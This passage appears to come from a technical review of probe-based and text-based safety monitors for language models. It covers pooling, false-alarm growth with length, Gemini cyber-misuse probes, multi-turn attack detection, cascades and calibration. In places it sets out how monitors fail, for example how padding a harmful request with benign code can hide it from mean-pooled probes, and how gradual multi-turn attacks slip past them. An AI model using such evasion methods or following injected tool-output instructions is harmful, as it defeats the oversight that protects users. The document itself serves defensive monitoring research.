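$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{g_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j \le n+1} e^{g_j}}$$

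The formula lets a monitor discard old tokens and shows why the average responds less to each new token as the input grows. After 900,000 ordinary tokens, a new token with a $g_j$ of 4 moves the average only 0.006% of the way to that token's value, while the EMA always moves halfway.

### How false alarms grow with length

The maximum finds the harmful tokens at any length, but it also gives every benign token a chance to set off a false alarm. If each benign token has a probability $p$ of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm somewhere in the input is

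$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is one in ten million, this probability is 0.01% for 1,000 tokens but about 9% for 900,000. To keep it at 1% for the longer input, $p$ would have to be about one in 90 million.

Real tokens aren't independent, because a passage that produces a wrong score at one token will probably produce one at the next. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without assuming independence, the false alarm rate can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). If false crossings always came in runs of ten, the 9% would fall to about 0.9%. A team therefore has to measure the rate on long inputs, because it can't calculate it from the rate for single tokens.

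That takes more data than it might seem. To set a threshold that keeps false alarms below a rate $a$ with confidence $1-\delta$, Gao's method needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-a)}$$

independent benign inputs. For 95% confidence, this is 59 inputs for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. A single input of 900,000 tokens counts once.

Many chances for a false alarm can also force the threshold so high that the monitor catches nothing. Gao tested a monitor that predicted from mean activations whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But each case included ten attempts, and Gao chose the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao treats this sample as insufficient because he had required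 40 such cases in advance.

### Gemini probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared pooling methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read hidden states from the middle of the model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to identify because many legitimate security questions resemble them.

Kramár and colleagues trained the main probes on about 3,200 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn attacks. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation prompts. They also chose the thresholds using short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

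The long benign test used ordinary coding requests surrounded by code from public repositories, with prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had a similar structure, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The multi-turn tests used synthetic conversations about security, some of which escalated to an attack while others stayed harmless.

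| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long benign | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, multi-turn benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention-trained probe, scored by maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
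| Attention-weighted probe, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and nearly every long one. The ordinary attention-weighted probe did little better on long attacks. It had learned its token weights from short prompts, where a modest difference in weight is enough for the harmful tokens to dominate the combined score.

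Training the attention-weighted probe on long inputs solved this without changing the formula. But the hidden states for so many tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out raised the training cost 22-fold. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work got similar results on long inputs after training only on short ones. It takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

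Weighting tokens within a window reduces the protection against stray tokens. In the earlier example, the stray token's $g_j$ of 4 would give it about 86% of the weight in its window, raising the window's score from −0.3 to 5.0. The selected probe's low false alarm rate suggests that its weights are usually less concentrated than this, or that stray tokens with high scores are rare.

Small differences between the best methods don't mean much. The paper gives two sizes for the set of long attacks, 1,718 and 436, but most of the percentages fit a set of 231. If the set did contain 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven and the EMA probe missed four. The gap between the mean probe and either of these two probes is far too large to be due to chance.

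The advantage of the maximum and the rolling window depends on how much text length changes between training and testing. Kramár and colleagues tested similar probes on another model, Gemma 2 9B, with training and test texts from the same datasets. The median AUROCs of the attention-weighted, maximum and rolling-window versions were within 0.01 of one another.

### Thresholds chosen on short prompts

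Much of the maximum's 43.97% false alarm rate may come from the choice of threshold. The highest of 900,000 token scores tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000, even if each score is just as reliable, so a threshold chosen on short prompts will be too low for long ones.

Kramár and colleagues also report results with a missed attack weighted one fifth as heavily as before, which favours higher thresholds. For the attention-trained probe scored by maximum, false alarms on long inputs fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, while missed attacks rose only from 0% to 2.16%. For the EMA probe, false alarms fell from 13.55% to 4.19% and missed attacks rose from 1.73% to 4.76%. The weighting also affects which of the 100 training runs the researchers keep, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. The mean probe missed every long attack under this weighting.

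False alarms also grew less with length than they would have if tokens behaved independently. The EMA probe flagged 1.01% of short benign prompts and 13.55% of long ones. If the long prompts were 90 times as long, it would have flagged about 60% of them under independence.

The type of text can matter more than its length. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. One probe scored each token separately and flagged a session if any score crossed a threshold. The researchers had set that threshold to flag 5% of benign conversations in a validation set built for cyber misuse, but the probe flagged only 0.65% of the coding sessions. In contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged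 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

### How much of the token-level signal survived

The two linear probes in the table provide the clearest evidence about hidden states. Both learn from mean scores on short prompts, and they differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. The EMA probe caught more than 98% of long attacks, while the mean probe caught less than 1%. The harmful tokens must still have been scoring well above most of the surrounding text, because pooling can't recover a difference that isn't in the scores. The EMA probe also left 86% of the long benign inputs unflagged, so it wasn't catching attacks by flagging everything.

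Attacks at the start of the input provide little evidence for this conclusion, because causal masking gives their tokens the same scores as in a short prompt. Kramár and colleagues don't give separate results for each placement. But if the three placements were equally common, the overall miss rate of 1.73% means that the rate for any one of them could be at most about 5%. The probe must therefore have caught most of the requests that came after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

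A probe can still catch a request if its scores change. If the threshold is 2, a drop from 6 to 3 doesn't change the decision. The selected probe missed a larger share of short attacks (8.58%) than of long ones (3.03%), but the two sets contained different requests, and the long attacks may have been more obvious. A direct test would be to run the probe on the same request alone and after the repositories, then compare the scores token by token.

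The surrounding code also contained no arguments for compliance and didn't give the model a role. In that respect, it was probably more like the stories that had little effect on Gemma's truth readings than the conversations that reversed them. The Gemini result is therefore good evidence that a misuse signal can persist through a lot of neutral text, but little evidence about persuasive text.

It also concerns a probe for cyber misuse, not the refusal direction. Experts labelled the attacks by what the user was asking for, so the probe is closer to a harmfulness probe than a refusal probe. Refusal probes usually read one template token near the reply, so they have no token scores to combine, and changing the pooling method won't help if their readings fade in a long context.

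### Attacks that develop over several turns

The selected probe caught nearly all the long attacks but missed 26.25% of the multi-turn ones. Training the attention-weighted probe on long inputs lowered its miss rate on multi-turn attacks only from 35.91% to 29.34%. Recognising an attack that develops over a conversation is evidently a separate problem from handling a long input.

The EMA probe missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless security conversations, so its alarms do little to distinguish the two. On long inputs, the same probe flagged 98% of attacks and 14% of benign prompts. Changing the pooling method therefore helped the probe separate harmful from benign inputs much better in the long-input test, but in the multi-turn test it mostly made the probe flag more conversations of both kinds.

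The probe may miss multi-turn attacks because they begin with harmless or ambiguous messages and gradually become explicit. A ten-token window is enough to detect such an attack only if the hidden states of those tokens already combine information from the relevant parts of the conversation. The small number of multi-turn attacks in the training data could also explain the misses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Other monitors carry information from one turn to the next instead of relying on the highest-scoring window.

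### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A prompted language model did better than the selected probe on multi-turn attacks, missing 13.51%, but running one on every request is expensive. Developers can combine the two in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues use a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$, and for an input with probe score $S$ the decision is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{pass} & \text{if } S \le \tau_1 \\
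\text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\
\text{flag} & \text{if } S \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

With thresholds of 1 and 4, for example, an input that scores 0.5 passes, one that scores 5 sets off an alarm, and one that scores 2 goes to the language model. Cunningham and colleagues use only one threshold, and every input that scores above it goes to the language model.

The average cost per request is $C_1 + f C_2$, where $C_1$ is the probe's cost, $C_2$ is the language model's cost and $f$ is the share of requests that the probe passes to the language model. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the language model and passes on 5% of requests, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the language model on every request. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost of their strongest classifier more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

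Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when only a few per cent of prompts were sent to Flash (the paper gives both 8% and 3%) and rose when more were sent. This can happen because the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash would get wrong. However, the error bars are wide, and the weighted error combines all the test sets, so it doesn't show how well the cascade handles long inputs.

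The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as the first layer and a model-based reviewer as the second.

In a cascade, the language model never receives inputs that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, so the cascade misses any attacks among them. If the probe averages its token scores, an attacker could hide a request from both stages by adding enough harmless code. A probe that uses the maximum score resists this, and the language model can correct some of the probe's false alarms before they affect users.

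Those false alarms still cost money, especially on long inputs. Suppose one request in a hundred is 900,000 tokens long and the others are 1,000. The long requests then contain about 90% of all the tokens. If the language model is priced by the token, the cascade's cost depends mainly on how often the probe gives uncertain scores on long inputs, which a test on short prompts can't measure.

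## Monitors that follow a conversation over time

The rolling-window probe for Gemini still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Attention can carry information about earlier turns into a late hidden state, but a probe that scores only that state can't measure how the conversation reached it. Some researchers therefore measure how far hidden states move from turn to turn. Others give the probe a memory that it updates at every token.

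### Path length

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, starts from the idea that a multi-turn attack goes through phases. The attacker builds trust, steers towards a subject and finally makes the harmful request, and each phase should move the hidden state to a different region. To measure this, Kulkarni gave a model the conversation up to each user turn and recorded the hidden state $v_t$ at the last token, in a middle layer. Five numbers summarise the path up to turn $t$:

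- the size of the latest move, $\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert$
- the cosine similarity between $v_t$ and $v_{t-1}$
- the total path length, $C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1}\rVert$
- the change in move size since the previous turn
- the average move size so far

For example, if the hidden state goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(4, 4)$ and then to $(4, 1)$, the moves have lengths of 5 and 3. The path length is 8, the change in move length is −2, the average move length is 4, and the cosine similarity between the last two states is 0.86.

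An XGBoost classifier, which combines 300 small decision trees, takes the full hidden state and these five numbers as input. It estimates the probability that the turn is adversarial, and the monitor flags the conversation if this probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

Kulkarni tested the method on Gemma 3 27B with 597 attacks and 200 harmless conversations, all written by another language model. The classifier detected 76.2% of attacks from the hidden state alone and 93.8% with the five numbers added. The false alarm rate was 3.5% (seven of 200). The paper also reports 89.2% detection with 0.5% false alarms for what appears to be the same test. Adding the five numbers therefore improved detection by about 13 or 18 percentage points, depending on which result is used. The sample of 200 harmless conversations is too small to measure such low false alarm rates precisely. On three other models,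 with 24 to 70 billion parameters, the method detected 94% to 96% of attacks with 1% to 2% false alarms.

Path length alone is a poor sign of harm. It can never decrease, and a harmless chat that moves from a recipe to a tax form to a coding problem also has a long path. In a larger test that included real chats, a threshold on path length alone caught at least 99% of attacks but flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations. The full hidden state keeps false alarms low, so the monitor must depend on more than the amount of movement. Kulkarni leaves a comparison with harmless conversations on matching topics to future work. That comparison would help show whether the five numbers measure steering by an attacker or just changes of subject.

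### Results on real chats

A version of the monitor trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of the harmless chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. After Kulkarni added real chats to the training data, the Gemma monitor detected 58.3% of the adversarial chats and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. Across models and training set-ups, the monitors detected between 47% and 71% of the adversarial chats.

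The monitors detected 53% to 66% of attacks in chats of up to 20 turns, but only 31% to 42% in longer ones. The false alarm rate also fell, from around 5% to between 0% and 2.9%. Since both rates fell, the monitors' scores were probably lower overall in long chats, and a lower threshold for those chats might recover some of the missed attacks.

For the mixed training data, the paper reports a summary figure of 85% to 89% detection with 2% to 4% false alarms, but this is less informative about real use. Only 166 of the 963 attacks in that test came from real chats, and an automatic filter labeled those by flagging individual messages. A flagged message may be a single crude request rather than part of a gradual attack, so the real-chat results partly measure how often the monitor agrees with a text filter.

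### Net displacement

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, also use changes between turns, but they keep the direction of each change. They train a linear probe $w$ on these changes and add up its scores over the conversation. If $a_k$ is the hidden state after turn $k$ and $a_0$ is the state before the first message, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} w \cdot (a_k - a_{k-1}) = w \cdot (a_t - a_0)$$

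When the changes between consecutive hidden states are added up, every state except the first and last cancels, so the monitor computes an ordinary probe score for the current state and subtracts the score at the start. In the example with a path length of 8, the net displacement is $(3, 1)$, which has a length of about 3.2. Subtracting the starting score helps when, for example, a long system prompt shifts every hidden state in the conversation by the same amount. Subtraction doesn't remove a shift that builds up over forty turns, so a fixed threshold can still fail.

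Das and Fioretto tested the method on 20-turn conversations in which a user tries to extract private information from an insurance assistant. The monitor missed no attacks, but the test seems to have contained at most 40 attacks. A monitor that misses 7% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 40.

*TrajGuard* (2026) tracks hidden states within a single reply instead of across turns. It detected 95% of attacks because these states tend to drift towards harmful regions as the model replies to a disguised harmful request.

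### A probe with memory

The moving average in some of Anthropic's probes is a simple memory, but it covers little more than the last few tokens. A recurrent probe can instead learn which tokens to keep. One design, the minGRU, updates a list of numbers $m_j$ at each token $j$:

$$m_j = (1 - z_j) \odot m_{j-1} + z_j \odot \tilde m_j$$

The probe computes the new content $\tilde m_j$ and the gates $z_j$, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current hidden state. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If a gate stays at 0.001 through 1,000 routine tokens, about 37% of the stored value remains.

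Alfano and colleagues built a minGRU probe to detect cyber misuse of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe compresses one layer's hidden state from 5,120 coordinates to 64 and keeps a memory of 128 numbers. They trained it on about 52,000 agent traces, which are records of an agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls. Half of the traces were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000. A language model divided each trace into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless unless it was unclear.

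The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set. The table gives results on separate test traces.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe that scores each token separately | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
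| Attention-weighted probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

At this setting, memory made little difference to whether a monitor flagged a harmful trace, but it helped the monitor find the harmful parts within it. The memory probe also flagged more harmless chunks than the token-by-token probe, which accounts for some of its lead. It still led in a comparison at equal false alarm rates of up to 10%, scoring 0.884 against 0.835 for the token-by-token probe and 0.781 for Kimi K3, where guessing scores 0.5. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the differences per trace were larger. The memory probe detected 80.2% of harmful traces, the token-by-token probe 75.7% and Kimi K3 64.9%.

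A probe with memory may also keep flagging text after the harmful part has ended. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless traces. Many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably lower than 21%.

A high detection rate per trace can also hide late alarms. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, 795 (28%) triggered their first alarm only after the first harmful chunk, and 168 triggered none. The 94.1% detection rate includes the late detections, although the agent may already have acted by then.

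### Training labels for part of a conversation

Alfano and colleagues also trained matched probes with one label for each whole trace. These were slightly better at identifying harmful traces, but much worse at locating the harm. On the same scale, a typical pair of probes scored 0.900 for harmful requests with chunk labels and 0.641 with trace labels. Kulkarni had a similar problem. With one label per conversation, the monitor flagged 50% to 59% of harmless synthetic conversations, compared with 0.5% to 2% with a label for each turn. A single label marks the innocent opening of an attack as harmful, even though it looks like the opening of a harmless conversation.

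*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's production classifiers, deals with this through the training loss instead of more detailed labels. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. The researchers instead weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

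where $z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, an opening token that scores −4 and a later token that scores 4 get weights of about 0.0003 and 0.9997. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost.

Anthropic's probe is linear and reads every layer. In December 2025, the company ran the full system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. These results are good evidence that false alarms are rare in ordinary use. They are less informative about long contexts, because the researchers cut off the attack data at 20,000 tokens when they analysed the probe.

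### Monitors that read text

A language model that reads the transcript in place of a probe also has to process a long context. In the traces that Alfano and colleagues generated by automated attack, both probes and text monitors became worse at identifying harmful chunks as the amount of preceding text grew. The memory probe performed best throughout. Only 29 traces reached 128,000 tokens of preceding text. The content also varied with length, so length may not be the only cause of the decline.

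*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop. Average performance across all seven fell smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern.

Adding the conversation history can make a text classifier miss more attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with and without earlier turns, setting its threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations. On one set of machine-written attacks, the share it missed rose from 22.6% without the history to 60.6% with it. The history increased misses in all eight comparisons that used machine-written attacks. In the four that used attacks written by people, it changed the miss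 rate by less than four percentage points. A larger classifier might make better use of the history.

Text monitors did better than probes in some of Alfano and colleagues' other tests. All three language models they tried detected isolated cyber requests with few false alarms better than the memory probe did. They also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions, though the researchers scored those sessions differently for text monitors. The main test favoured the probe because it had learned from the same labelling process that produced the test labels, while the language models had only a written policy to follow.

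A probe's advantage may also depend little on the exact hidden states that produced a reply. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an inserted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original computations, while others used the same model's computations on the same text with different chat formatting or an added system prompt. The original computations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The tasks were short and had one-token answers, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a long conversation.

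### Testing by depth and position

Some recent probe studies did not test long conversations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on 13 sets of chat prompts and described extending the probes to multi-turn inputs as "a conjecture, not a result". A team that wants to use such a probe in long conversations therefore has to run its own tests.

One approach is to insert the same pairs of harmful and harmless requests at turns 1, 10, 20 and 40, and read the same kind of token each time. Before the request, some conversations should contain neutral filler and others harmless discussion of the same subject. Monitors that use path length also need filler that changes subject often, since each change may lengthen the path. Teams can run these tests on saved conversations. When Oldfield and colleagues replayed the exact tokens of an exchange, their monitors performed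 almost as well as they did with the keys and values stored during the original run.

At each depth, the team can compare the old probe with one refitted on half of the conversations and tested on the other half.

| Result at turn forty | Likely explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| All scores have shifted, but the old probe's AUROC is unchanged | The threshold is out of date | Set a new threshold for that depth |
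| The old probe's AUROC has fallen, but a refitted probe works | The direction is out of date | Train on long conversations |
| Neither the old nor the refitted probe works | The chosen token and layer no longer separate the classes linearly | Try another token, layer or kind of monitor |
| The refitted probe works, but so does counting turns or words | The probe may be tracking the progress of the conversation | Compare only conversations at the same turn |

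The team should also measure the angle between the old and refitted directions, but use it only as a clue. David and Fomin computed a separate direction for malicious inputs from each of several datasets. On Gemma, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, but the average of the directions from all but one dataset still ranked malicious inputs from the remaining dataset above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.74. When they added a short instruction to classify the input and read the probe at the instruction's last token, the cosine similarity rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93. A fixed instruction would also give a monitor the same final token at every turn, though nobody seems to have tested whether it stabilises the direction late in a conversation.

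### Thresholds and errors per conversation

A threshold needs to be checked on each kind of traffic as well as at each depth. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of harmless traces overall. At that threshold, the memory probe flagged 2.5% of the harmless traces from their automated attacks, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan, although the last figure is very uncertain.

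*Conf-Guard* sets a threshold for a monitor that updates a score at each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. To stop a share $\gamma$ of attacks in time, a developer collects $n$ attack conversations and chooses the most lenient threshold that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of them before the user sees a harmful reply. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop 58. A new attack drawn from the same population then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time. With fewer than 19 attacks, only a threshold that ends every conversation can meet the 95% target.

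Zhang and colleagues found that this guarantee usually but not always held when the test attacks used strategies missing from the calibration set. Calibrating on ten-turn attacks also can't guarantee performance at forty turns. The guarantee is an average over all conversations, so if 90% of attacks are short and the monitor stops 99% of them, it can meet a 95% target while stopping only 59% of the long ones. A developer who needs 95% at turn forty has to calibrate on conversations of that length.

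False alarms add up over turns much as they do over tokens. In forty-turn conversations, a monitor that wrongly stops 0.05% of queries could interrupt one conversation in fifty if its errors are independent, or one in two thousand if they all fall in the same few conversations. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the false-alarm rate per conversation.
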